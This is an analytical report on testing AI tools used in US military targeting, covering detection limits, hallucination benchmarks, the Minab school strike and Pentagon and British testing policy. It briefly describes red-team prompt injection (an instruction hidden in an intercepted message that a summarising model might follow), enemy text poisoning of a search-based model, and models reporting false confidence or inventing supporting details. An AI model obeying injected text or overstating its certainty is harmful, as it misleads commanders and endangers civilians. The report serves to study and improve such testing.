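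Small targets are hard to identify in satellite images that cover a large area. In a sharp commercial image, each pixel covers about 30 cm of ground, so a launcher 12 m long and 3 m wide takes up about 40 by 10 pixels. An image of a 10 km by 10 km area is about 33,000 pixels wide. If software shrinks it to 2,000 pixels wide to suit a general model, the launcher is only two or three pixels long. Software can instead split the image into more than 1,100 tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. But if the model wrongly reports a launcher in 1% of the empty tiles, each image produces about a dozen false alarms.

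An analyst can check a detector's count because the detector draws a box around each object it counts. A vision-language model can write "15 vehicles" without marking any of them, so the analyst has to count them again to check the total.

The wording of a request can also encourage a false answer, since "Where is the launcher?" implies that there is one. Researchers could test for this by erasing a launcher from an image and repeating the question, a method Gurram used with medical images. They would also need many images without a launcher, because almost no real tiles contain one.

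Scores can also mislead for small objects, because evaluators usually count a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, often by half of the area that the two boxes cover together. If a box is the right size but sits two pixels too far right and two too low, the overlap is 92% for an object 100 pixels square, and the detection counts. For an object 10 pixels square, the overlap is 47%, and the evaluator records both a miss and a false alarm, although an analyst would have found the vehicle either way. Unmanned Systems Technology makes this point about mean average precision, the standard summary score for detectors. It adds that a score based on single frames ignores the benefit of tracking an object through a video. Tracking helps when a vehicle drives out from behind a building, but much less when it stays under the same net.

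Public collections of labelled overhead images mostly show civilian things, such as ships in harbours, aircraft at airports and cars in car parks. They are a fair test of some skills a military user needs, including counting and finding small objects. A model that can't count parked cars is unlikely to count tanks under trees. Good results are much weaker evidence that a model will work on a battlefield, because nobody hides civilian cars under nets or builds decoys of them, and the images may not come from the radar or infrared sensors that an army uses. Maven's detectors failed when they moved from one military theatre to another, and the change from civilian to battlefield images is larger.

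### What HalluLens does and does not measure

War on the Rocks argues for better Pentagon testing by citing the HalluLens benchmark, reporting that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries and invent answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models, all 2024 or earlier versions of today's products, on questions that contained no images.

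The first range comes from 5,000 short questions that the researchers generated from Wikipedia pages, such as who played the flute on a particular song. The models had to answer from memory. The percentages count wrong answers only among the questions that a model tried to answer, which makes a large difference:

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong when it answered | Wrong among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
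| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 85% | 73% |

The last column follows from the other two. The 13 models answered between about 8% and 75% of all questions wrongly. The 85% comes from a small open model that was not considered frontier even then, as does the 94%, which is the rate at which Mistral 7B accepted invented animals, plants, bacteria and medicines as real. On the same test, Llama 3.1 405B did so 11% of the time and GPT-4o 66%.

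More importantly, recalling a fact and detecting an object are different tasks. A model asked who played the flute must rely on what it learned in training, whereas a model asked to find a launcher in a satellite image has the evidence in its input. It could answer every factual question about the launcher correctly and still miss it in the image, or detect it but give the wrong year of manufacture. A score for factual recall therefore doesn't predict how often a model will miss objects or raise false alarms in imagery.

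HalluLens distinguishes answers that conflict with a model's training data from answers that conflict with the text it has just received. For the second kind, it cites a test in which models summarised news articles. GPT-4o's hallucination rate in that test was 1.5%, compared with 45% when it answered the Wikipedia questions from memory. The lower figure is more relevant to Maven, because a language model that summarises 300 detections also works from supplied text.

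The summary test is probably still too optimistic, because it looks for claims that the article does not support, so a summary that leaves out the only air-defence radar could pass. It also uses news articles, which are more orderly than intelligence. Bang and colleagues describe another benchmark, FaithEval, in which models received documents that contradicted one another or did not contain the answer. When the answer was missing, the models often gave a confident wrong answer instead of stating that it could not be determined.

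## Which errors matter most when AI helps identify military targets?

If a detector labels a bus "military vehicle", an analyst with a clear picture can correct the label. Other errors occur before the detector runs or after it finishes, and the picture on the screen may not show them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | How it can arise | Possible consequence | What could reveal it |
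|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian object classed as military | A detector takes a water lorry for a launcher | Strike on civilians | A look from another angle or with another sensor |
| Missed threat | A launcher under trees scores below the detector's threshold | A missile hits a base | Often nothing until it fires |
| Outdated record treated as current | Barracks become a clinic and nobody changes the entry | Precise strike on the wrong place | New imagery, local knowledge |
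| False corroboration | Three reports copy one mistaken entry | Staff stop looking for reasons to doubt | Tracing each report to its origin |
| Invented detail in a summary | A language model adds guards that no source mentions | A weak case looks strong | Comparing the summary with its sources |
| Failure in new conditions | Snow, forest or netting changes how vehicles look | More misses and more wrong labels | Tests on local images |
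| Deception | The enemy builds decoys or spreads false reports | Wasted weapons, hidden forces, dead civilians | Evidence that the enemy can't easily control |

For planned strikes, the most dangerous of these errors are probably outdated records and false corroboration, because every later check may start from the same wrong entry. In air defence, missed threats matter most. There are no public data on how often each error happens, so this ranking is based on reasoning and a few known cases, mainly one from the first day of the 2026 war against Iran.

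### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The fullest account of how it became a target is a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies mainly on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who say that two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) refers more cautiously to at least one US missile.

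Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to about 180. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. Soon after the strike, a journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the Iranian regime had confirmed any figure (*Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). The US government has not published a death toll.

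Commercial satellites photographed the site for years, so outsiders can check part of what went wrong. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Military Times cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall between the school and the compound to between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg's review of the images found that the walls and separate entrances were apparently complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. Reuters found that the school also had a website and active social media accounts.

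The only accounts of what happened inside the US military come from officials, who say the site was still classified as an IRGC facility. They say one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database that targeting staff use.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* recounts a New York Times report that targeting officials relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial pictures, because imagery from around 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground. The officials' images may have been older than reported or too coarse to show these features, or perhaps nobody examined them for signs of a school.

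Staff had little time to discover the mistake. According to The New Indian Express, which summarises Bloomberg's findings, negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how well they fitted the operation's aims. The Los Angeles Times account says that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. General Caine's statement that the campaign followed months or years of planning does not contradict this, because a target can stay on a list for years without anyone checking it again.

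The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. After a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent such harm. Defense Secretary Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in all. The team at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the Minab strike, shrank from ten people to one. Officials say no one on the team reviewed the school site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such a review had become routine but was not mandatory. It includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, so it might have found the school, but the officials could not say whether it would have been enough.

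Finally, some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The officials do not know why staff believed this, but they describe the belief as part of an excessive reliance on the platform's AI.

### The dispute over the causes

Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven, but that users often come to expect more of such a tool than the contract promises.

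Both Palantir and its critics may be right. If the contract never required Maven to detect outdated records, the software could have met its specification and still failed in use, a failure of validation rather than verification, because people relied on it for a check it didn't perform.

According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge of the strike but reached a similar view, that the missiles had almost certainly gone to the coordinates they were given. This explanation fits the known facts about the record, but it doesn't rule out a role for the software. People who expect software to catch old data have less reason to check it themselves, so the human error and the reliance on AI may have reinforced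 each other.

No public report shows that a generative model chose the school. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site went into Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. The newspaper does not specify whether a language model, other software or a person recommended it. If a model did rank the site highly, it may have reasoned correctly from a false record, because the record described an IRGC site and the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list. A more accurate model would not have corrected that record.

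In September 2026, a fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to the Straits Times article *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the experts concluded that the United States had not adequately confirmed that the building was a military objective, as the law of precautions requires, and had acted recklessly despite a substantial risk that it was civilian. They found no evidence of military use. The US State Department rejected the report, whose findings are not legally binding.

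The mission's account also differs from Bloomberg's. It describes US intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the officials who spoke to Bloomberg stress the old classification. These could both have played a part, since a report of a commander would seem more believable if the database listed the place as an IRGC facility. But if the mission is right, updating the building's record would not have been enough, and someone would also have had to verify the recent claim that the commander was there.

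The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile meant for the compound next door. But planners may not have known that the building was a school. A preliminary US assessment, which a source described to CBS News, found that the United States was "likely" responsible but had not deliberately targeted a school.

The Pentagon's report could settle some of these questions. In May, Admiral Cooper told Congress that the investigation was coming to an end, and officials later said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth wanted to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would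 require the Pentagon to release it. As of 22 November, the US government had still not named the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report that draws on The Atlantic.

### Right about the image, wrong about the target

Suppose a detector correctly labels a two-storey building in a new satellite picture as "building", with a score of 0.99. To attack the building lawfully, a commander also needs to know who uses it today and whether the coordinates in the order belong to it. The score doesn't measure either of these, so even a perfect result on an image recognition test would not have protected the school.

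Small error rates in the records also add up over a long target list. If one record in 1,000 describes a former military site that civilians now use, a list of 1,000 targets has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one such site.

An armed force could estimate this error rate by checking a random sample of records against new evidence. By the rule of three, 300 checked records without a mistake would show that fewer than about 1% are wrong, which could still leave about ten wrong targets in a list of 1,000. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 records without finding a mistake, three times as many as the list contains. Rechecking every target on the list before the strike would be less work and much safer. Sampling is more useful for finding which parts of a database are in the worst condition.

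Part of the remedy needs no generative AI. An ordinary database query can list every proposed target whose newest image is more than a year old, but only if it uses the date of the evidence. If an officer reapproves an old entry without looking at new images, the entry gets a new date even though its evidence is no newer. A language model's new summary can hide the age of its sources in the same way.

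New imagery would not show every change either. It can show a playground, but an office block looks the same from above after its military tenants move out. For such buildings, staff need other evidence, such as local records, intercepted communications or the occupants' own websites.

A vision-language model might help with this work. Staff could give it a recent picture and ask what the building is used for, without mentioning that the database lists an IRGC facility, because models tend to report what a question implies. The model could also search for a school's website or compare the notes stored in several systems. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. The number they missed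 is not public, and without that figure the new functions could encourage the same misplaced trust as before.

Organisers of an exercise could measure this by adding records they know are out of date to a list of targets, giving the usual staff the usual time to check it, and counting how many of them reach the commander. The result would reflect the combined performance of Maven, the data and the staff.

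### When several sources repeat one mistake

Many people review a US target before a crew launches a weapon. According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the Minab site was military stayed high throughout this process. Each approval may have looked like further evidence, although the people approving the target were relying on the same classification.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a site is as likely to be civilian as military, and that a source labels 90% of military sites and 10% of civilian sites as military. If the source labels this site military, the odds that it is military rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If two more independent sources of the same quality agree, each multiplies the odds by nine, which brings them to 729:1, or 99.9%.

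If the second and third sources copied the first, the odds that the target is correct are still 9 to 1. A commander who believes the three sources are independent would expect about one target in 730 to be wrong, when the true figure is one in ten.

A new, independent observation is therefore stronger evidence than any number of approvals based on the old record. If an equally reliable analyst looks at a recent picture and calls the site civilian, the odds that it is military fall from 9:1 back to 1:1, a 50% chance, which is far too low to justify bombing it. The 2019 analyst's remarks could have lowered the odds in this way if targeting staff had seen them.

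Software that gathers many sources in one place can make copies of the same information look like independent confirmation. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, but they are not all independent. One database entry might appear as a symbol on a map, a line in a target list and a sentence in a briefing. A language model asked to summarise the evidence could then write that "multiple sources" identify a site as military, which would be literally true but badly misleading because they all repeat the same entry.

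To prevent this, the system has to record where each claim came from and group claims with the same origin. This is difficult with intelligence reports because agencies often hide their sources even from colleagues. Two reports with different reference numbers may come from the same informant.

### Details that a summary adds or loses

A language model can make weak evidence look stronger without inventing anything. Suppose an old report reads "possible vehicle movement near the east gate, March 2016", and the model shortens it to "vehicle movement near the east gate". The summary omits the date and the word "possible", so a reader would probably assume that someone had seen vehicles there recently.

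A wrong classification can lead the model to invent details that seem to confirm it. If the input labels a place as an IRGC facility, the model becomes more likely to mention guards, antennas or military lorries, because descriptions of such facilities often include them. It may then describe guards that no source reported.

The harm grows when staff save the summary and the model later retrieves it as a source, because the next summary would cite the guards as reported fact. A second use of AI similarly made a doubtful claim look official in the case of the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded.

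Links from each sentence to its source make these errors easier to find, but only if someone opens them. They don't reveal what a summary leaves out, so a summary that omitted the 2019 remarks would have given its reader no link to them. Connecting the analyst's system to Maven might have helped, but a summary could still have left out the remarks for lack of space, given everything else that Maven held on more than 1,000 targets.

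### Missed threats

Missing a threat can get a military's own soldiers killed. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone that neither radar nor any other defence had detected hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six US soldiers. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) describes the Army's report, which the Associated Press obtained. Soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 am. At about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone struck some 20 minutes later.

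Nothing in the published accounts suggests that AI caused this miss. The example is useful because the all-clear changed what people did. Soldiers who knew that the radar might have missed something could have stayed under cover.

The threshold model shows when people should leave the bunkers. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a drone is on its way, and that the sensors detect 80% of drones and never raise a false alarm. If they detect nothing, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5%. If leaving the bunkers during an attack is 50 times as harmful as staying in them for no reason, people should stay until the chance is below 2%. Even with fairly good sensors, then, the absence of an alarm would not be enough for an all-clear.

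If a sensor, detector, analyst or summary misses a threat, the area looks empty to the commander. A report of "no launchers found" is reassuring only if the search would probably have found any that were there, so it helps if the map shows which areas sensors searched well, badly or not at all.

Missing launchers may also lead to choosing the wrong buildings. Software finds exposed targets more easily than hidden ones, and a fixed building already in a database doesn't have to be found. If commanders demand a certain number of targets per day while mobile launchers stay hidden, staff may fill the list with buildings, including some whose records are old. No public evidence shows that this happened in Minab, but the pressure to fill the list would exist in any fast campaign.

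### New conditions, camouflage and deception

Maven's detectors lost much of their accuracy in snow or unfamiliar terrain. The danger is greater if the software gives no warning of the decline. In 2021, according to Military Times, an Air Force general described an experimental targeting model that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. He said it had been trained on the wrong data. A commander who trusted the 90% figure would expect one identification in ten to be wrong, when about three in four would be.

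The effect of concealment depends on the object. Netting over a launcher hides the edges and shapes that a detector responds to, so the detector tends to miss it. Snow can hide the features that distinguish a tank from a lorry, causing wrong labels as well as misses. Lowering the detector's score threshold does not solve the problem if the score no longer reflects what is in the image.

Unlike camouflage, which hides real equipment, decoys imitate it to draw weapons away and use up an attacker's limited supply of missiles. The usual advice to seek a second source may not expose a decoy, because a satellite and a drone can independently capture accurate images of it. Those images would confirm the object's shape but not its purpose. A different kind of evidence, such as engine heat or a record of earlier movement, would help more, at least until the enemy learns to fake it.

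An enemy can also deceive a language model through text. If the enemy spreads a false claim about a building across many websites and messages, a model that searches open sources may find the claim repeatedly and treat the repetition as agreement between independent sources. The enemy could want the other side to bomb the building because civilian deaths would damage the attacker's reputation.

An analyst who fears deception may mistake signs of civilian life for a disguise. Armed forces do sometimes hide among civilians, and the journalist who spoke to Fox News alleged that Iran had used the Minab school in this way, saying that it served the children of IRGC naval personnel. Even if it did, those children were civilians, and their parents' work did not make the building a military objective. To dismiss the painted walls and the playground as camouflage, an analyst would have needed positive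 evidence of military use, which an old database entry could not provide.

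## How do armed forces test generative AI before and after fielding it?

An armed force can look for many of these errors before a war by testing the software together with its data and users. Testers start from a written requirement, test the data and the model, connect the model to other systems, attack it, try it with real users and monitor it in service. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, describes three types of testing. In developmental testing, contractors and the government look for faults in a design. In operational testing, the government checks whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives attack and destroys targets, so it matters less for software that summarises intelligence.

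### From the requirement to the model

An army might want a language model to summarise a day's satellite detections for its targeting staff. Testers could use a requirement that the model condense up to 500 detections into one page within a minute, omit no more than 1% of the launchers and air-defence radars, and make no claim without a source. The requirement would also name the region and the sensors, and it should list what the tool does not do. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated records, and a written statement that it did not would have given trainers a reason to correct that expectation.

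GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of purchases by four agencies including the Pentagon, found that companies sometimes offered AI tools to agencies that had set no specific requirements for AI. Without requirements to compare the results with, testers can measure what a tool does but can't tell whether it is good enough.

Next, testers check the data. If frames from one drone flight are in both the training set and the test set, the model gets credit for recognizing a vehicle from its training data, so testers should keep each flight entirely in one set. To test the model, they can write files with known contents, such as one with 299 routine detections and a note that a barracks is now a clinic. They run each file through the model several times and count the omissions and unsupported claims in its output.

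An army may have only a few dozen pictures of a rare launcher, many of them showing the same vehicle, so testers may have to add replicas and simulated images. Secrecy makes the shortage worse. A hospital can remove the patient's name from an X-ray and send the image to the software's developer, but the secret details of a satellite picture, such as its sharpness, location and date, are often the ones testers need. So the supplier's engineers may never see the picture on which their model failed.

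### Integration and red teaming

A model that passes tests on its own can fail once engineers connect it to other software. Rounding a latitude to two decimal places, for example, can shift a position by more than 500 metres, which hardly matters in a briefing but could be fatal in a strike order. Testers can trace individual detections through to the final order and check whether the location, time or degree of certainty has changed. They can also cut a data feed to see whether the system warns its users or carries on with old information.

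Hospital imaging systems mostly use common formats and are usually under one organisation's control. Maven, by contrast, combines data from many sources, and a tester may not have clearance to see all of it.

In red teaming, testers play the enemy. They might build decoys, or hide an instruction in an intercepted message to see whether the model follows text it should only summarise. If ten attacks fail, the army learns that those ten don't work, but it can't estimate an error rate for the next war, because nobody can randomly sample tricks the enemy hasn't invented yet. The enemy also tests the system, by trying different camouflage nets and noting which vehicles survive.

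A list of attacks that work against an AI tool would help an enemy, so armies keep such lists secret. As a result, the soldiers who use the tool may not learn about its weaknesses.

### Tests with real users

The strongest operational test would resemble a randomised trial. Organisers would give several targeting teams the same fictional campaign and give half of them the new tool. They would then count how many civilian sites and decoys each team sent to its commander, how many threats it missed and how long it took. The exercise should last for days, because users may start to trust a tool too much only after it has been right many times. It also needs many teams, because a team leader who dislikes the tool affects every target the team handles. Three teams with the tool and three without would therefore provide weak evidence, even if they judged thousands of targets.

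The organisers wrote the campaign, so they know the right answers, but not how closely it resembles a real war. The Swedish breast-screening trial did not have this problem, because it used real patients and doctors later found most of the cancers that screening had missed.

The timing of operational tests also suits aircraft better than software. According to GAO, US forces traditionally complete the first operational test on an early batch, before full-rate production. A software supplier, however, can give a new model to every user on the same day.

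### Monitoring and retesting

Armies can't follow up their strikes as reliably as hospitals follow up patients, but they have other ways to check the software. Analysts can search a random sample of images without seeing the software's output, and the platform can record which model version wrote each summary and what users corrected. An army also knows where its own lorries and launchers are parked, so it could count how many of them the detector finds in routine imagery each week. A sudden drop would reveal a bad update or the effect of the first snow. The count would not give the miss rate for enemy vehicles, because their crews try harder to hide them.

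A system needs retesting whenever it gets a new model, prompt or data source. Part of this takes little effort, because software can run the old test cases through the new version and flag differences. But a fixed set of cases gets out of date as the enemy changes its methods, and someone still has to judge whether a differently worded summary is correct. If an analyst needs half an hour per summary, the 300 cases without a miss needed to show a miss rate below about 1% take 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take ten analysts just as long, so a new model every month would leave them little time for other work.

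### What US policy requires

| Document | Status | Relevance to testing |
|---|---|---|
| Law on operational testing | Statute | An independent office approves operational test plans for major weapon programmes |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 edition) | Pentagon policy | Realistic tests of weapons with autonomous functions, repeated after changes |
| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Pentagon policy | Operational testing of systems that contain AI |
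| Generative AI toolkit (2024) | Guidance | Helps project teams to identify and reduce risks |
| AI strategy (January 2026) | Order by the defence secretary | Quick adoption of new models, and a board that can waive some rules |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | Order by the president | Standard test methods, and government approval of major model changes |

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. A language model that ranks targets for a commander does not meet that definition, even if it strongly influences the choice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous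 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

In the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth orders the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be available to troops within 30 days of public release. He makes this "a primary procurement criterion". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo also tells officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation. That could mean only speeding up slow tests, but the same sentence targets policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

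The board can't waive the law that requires independent approval of major test plans. It could apparently waive the directive and the manual, since both are the department's own rules. The undersecretary for research and engineering sets up the board and oversees developmental testing. Since 2025 the undersecretary has also been in charge of the AI office, which used to report to the deputy defence secretary. The office's acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move has helped it work faster. The move also makes one official responsible for delivering AI quickly, overseeing developmental testing and removing whatever slows delivery.

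President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security, on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. On testing, however, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is more demanding than the January strategy. It requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. By this high standard, a detector trained in the desert would also have to maintain its performance in other terrain.

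NSPM-11's rule on suppliers may be its most useful one for testers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a model troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives testers a chance to rerun their tests before an update, which a hospital renting a commercial model may not get. The memorandum does not explicitly require that retest, and it sets no maximum error rate.

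NSPM-11 also required an update of Directive 3000.09 by early September, with a review every year after that. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a legal summary, warned that the update might radically change the US approach to AI in warfare. Standard test methods were due for internal review in early October. Agencies are to publish them only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see how the government tests these systems. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

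A September 2026 software policy could help with routine retests. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that the policy connects operational evaluations to the automated pipelines that build and release software, and requires programmes to plan their tests early.

### Who is left to test

The independent office that oversees operational tests lost most of its civilian staff in 2025, after Hegseth ordered it to cut its workforce and any functions not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Posts in the four areas that cover air, naval, land and space warfare fell from 62 to 28 over the whole period.

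The office also shortened its oversight list from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Each post in those four areas now covers about six programmes, up from about four before the cuts. If the list had stayed at 265, each post would cover more than nine.

GAO acknowledges that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But staff told its auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also said that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stopped contract also disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months.

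Oversight is thinnest for the Pentagon's fastest programmes. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps. Staff feared that the armed services could choose this route to avoid certain tests.

The cuts leave fewer independent people to check whether tests are adequate. The figures don't show how much AI testing takes place, because they cover every kind of weapon, including ships and aircraft, and the services have their own test organisations.

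A second GAO report, from 14 October, covered AI directly. According to Military Times, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. In February, the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during the restructuring. A council that shares advice between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

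GAO also surveyed ten officials, each from a different AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, which carries NPR's account, gives these answers:

- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after fielding.
- Four said that the project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI.
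- Six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use.

The third answer may be a good sign, since teams that look for risks tend to find them. The first is more worrying, although some projects were at an early stage and their teams may not have planned that far ahead. Engineers can record model versions and user corrections much more easily if they build this in from the start. GAO picked ten projects out of more than 300, so the answers can't be read as percentages for the whole department.

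The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October.

### Can fielding and testing speed up together?

Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. In his strategy, he asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An army that spends a year testing one model may end up with a much worse tool than it could have had, because a new model can be much better than one released a few months earlier, as happened on Radiology's Last Exam. Real use also provides data that no laboratory has. For example, images from the war in Ukraine helped suppliers improve Maven's detectors.

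GAO's December 2025 report supports part of this case. The Pentagon expected 79 major weapon programmes to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version. According to GAO, many of the delays that programmes often blame on testing stem from unrealistic plans whose faults showed up only in the tests. GAO recommends involving testers early, testing in short cycles and asking users for feedback throughout. Better testing would then speed up fielding. The Pentagon accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations in full and five in part.

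The January strategy also relies on short cycles and user feedback, but it measures success differently. The AI office reports monthly on how quickly its main projects deploy, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". The listed measures do not include an error rate. A tool whose output analysts accept without checking would score well on usage. User feedback can also miss errors, because users rarely notice omissions.

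A newer model is probably better on average, but switching to it untested can still be a mistake. In an invented example, the current model misses 6% of launchers and the new one normally misses 4%, but there is a 10% chance that the new one has a hidden flaw and misses 40%. The new model's expected miss rate is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%, which is worse than the current model's. Switching without testing lowers the expected miss rate only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 5.6%. Such a flaw is realistic, since some medical models recognised other diseases but missed every collapsed lung.

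The army can adopt new models quickly and still test them carefully if it releases each one in stages. Staff could use a new model for memos within days, while targeting teams keep the old one until the retest is complete. The 30-day rule allows this because it requires the department to be able to deploy new models quickly, not to use them for everything. But staged release needs enough testers to finish the retest before the next model arrives. Between January and September 2026, the number of Maven users roughly doubled, while the independent test office started the year with half the civilian posts it had before the cuts.

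Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". Three Democratic senators wrote in September that they feared agencies had put rapid adoption ahead of effective governance. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, both armed services committees in Congress included teams to oversee and assess AI models in their versions of the 2026 defence act.

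### The British approach

The Ministry of Defence published Britain's main policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in 2024. Each part of the ministry, including the Royal Navy, appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Every year this officer submits a statement on whether the organisation follows the policy, with evidence that auditors can check. Teams manage most risks locally, but novel, high-risk or contentious uses may need approval from very senior officials or a minister.

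The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a first-year progress report, defines assurance as gathering evidence and arranging it into a logical argument, much like engineers' safety cases. It warns that without assurance the forces could adopt a system too early, while it is unsafe, or too late. It also claims that clear rules speed up adoption because development teams and suppliers know what they must show. Teams and industry reportedly welcomed the policy, but the report gives no figures on how long projects took before and after it.

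British policy and NSPM-11 both promise speed and reliability. Britain emphasizes who must sign for the evidence, while Washington's January strategy emphasizes how quickly a model reaches the troops. Neither approach guarantees good tests. The British officers are not testers and do not certify systems. The ministry calls its progress "formative", and every statement named the shortage of qualified staff as the most significant challenge. Work to turn general policy into instructions for particular uses is also unfinished. The progress report contains no error rates or test results, so it shows that a process exists but not whether any British system finds launchers reliably.

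### AI readiness levels

Armed forces already rate the maturity of new technology on a nine-point scale that NASA developed. It runs from level 1, where scientists have observed the basic principle, to level 9, where the finished system has worked in real missions. In a 2025 paper, Browne and Bailey argue that this scale misses problems specific to AI. They propose a separate readiness framework that would also assess qualities such as the system's reliability, its transparency and how well people can work with it.

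The old readiness scale suits a radio or an engine, which usually keeps its level once it has reached it. But a detector can lose its readiness when it moves from desert to forest, and a language model can lose it suddenly after an update. Maven's detectors had worked in real operations before they failed in the Ukrainian snow, so a commander there would have learned very little from a level 9 rating.

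An AI readiness level would therefore have to apply to one version, one task and one set of conditions, and eventually expire. For the summary tool, a label might read, "Operationally tested for launchers in desert imagery, model 4.1 with prompt 12, valid until either changes." A commander in a snowy forest would know from this label that nobody had tested the tool in those conditions.

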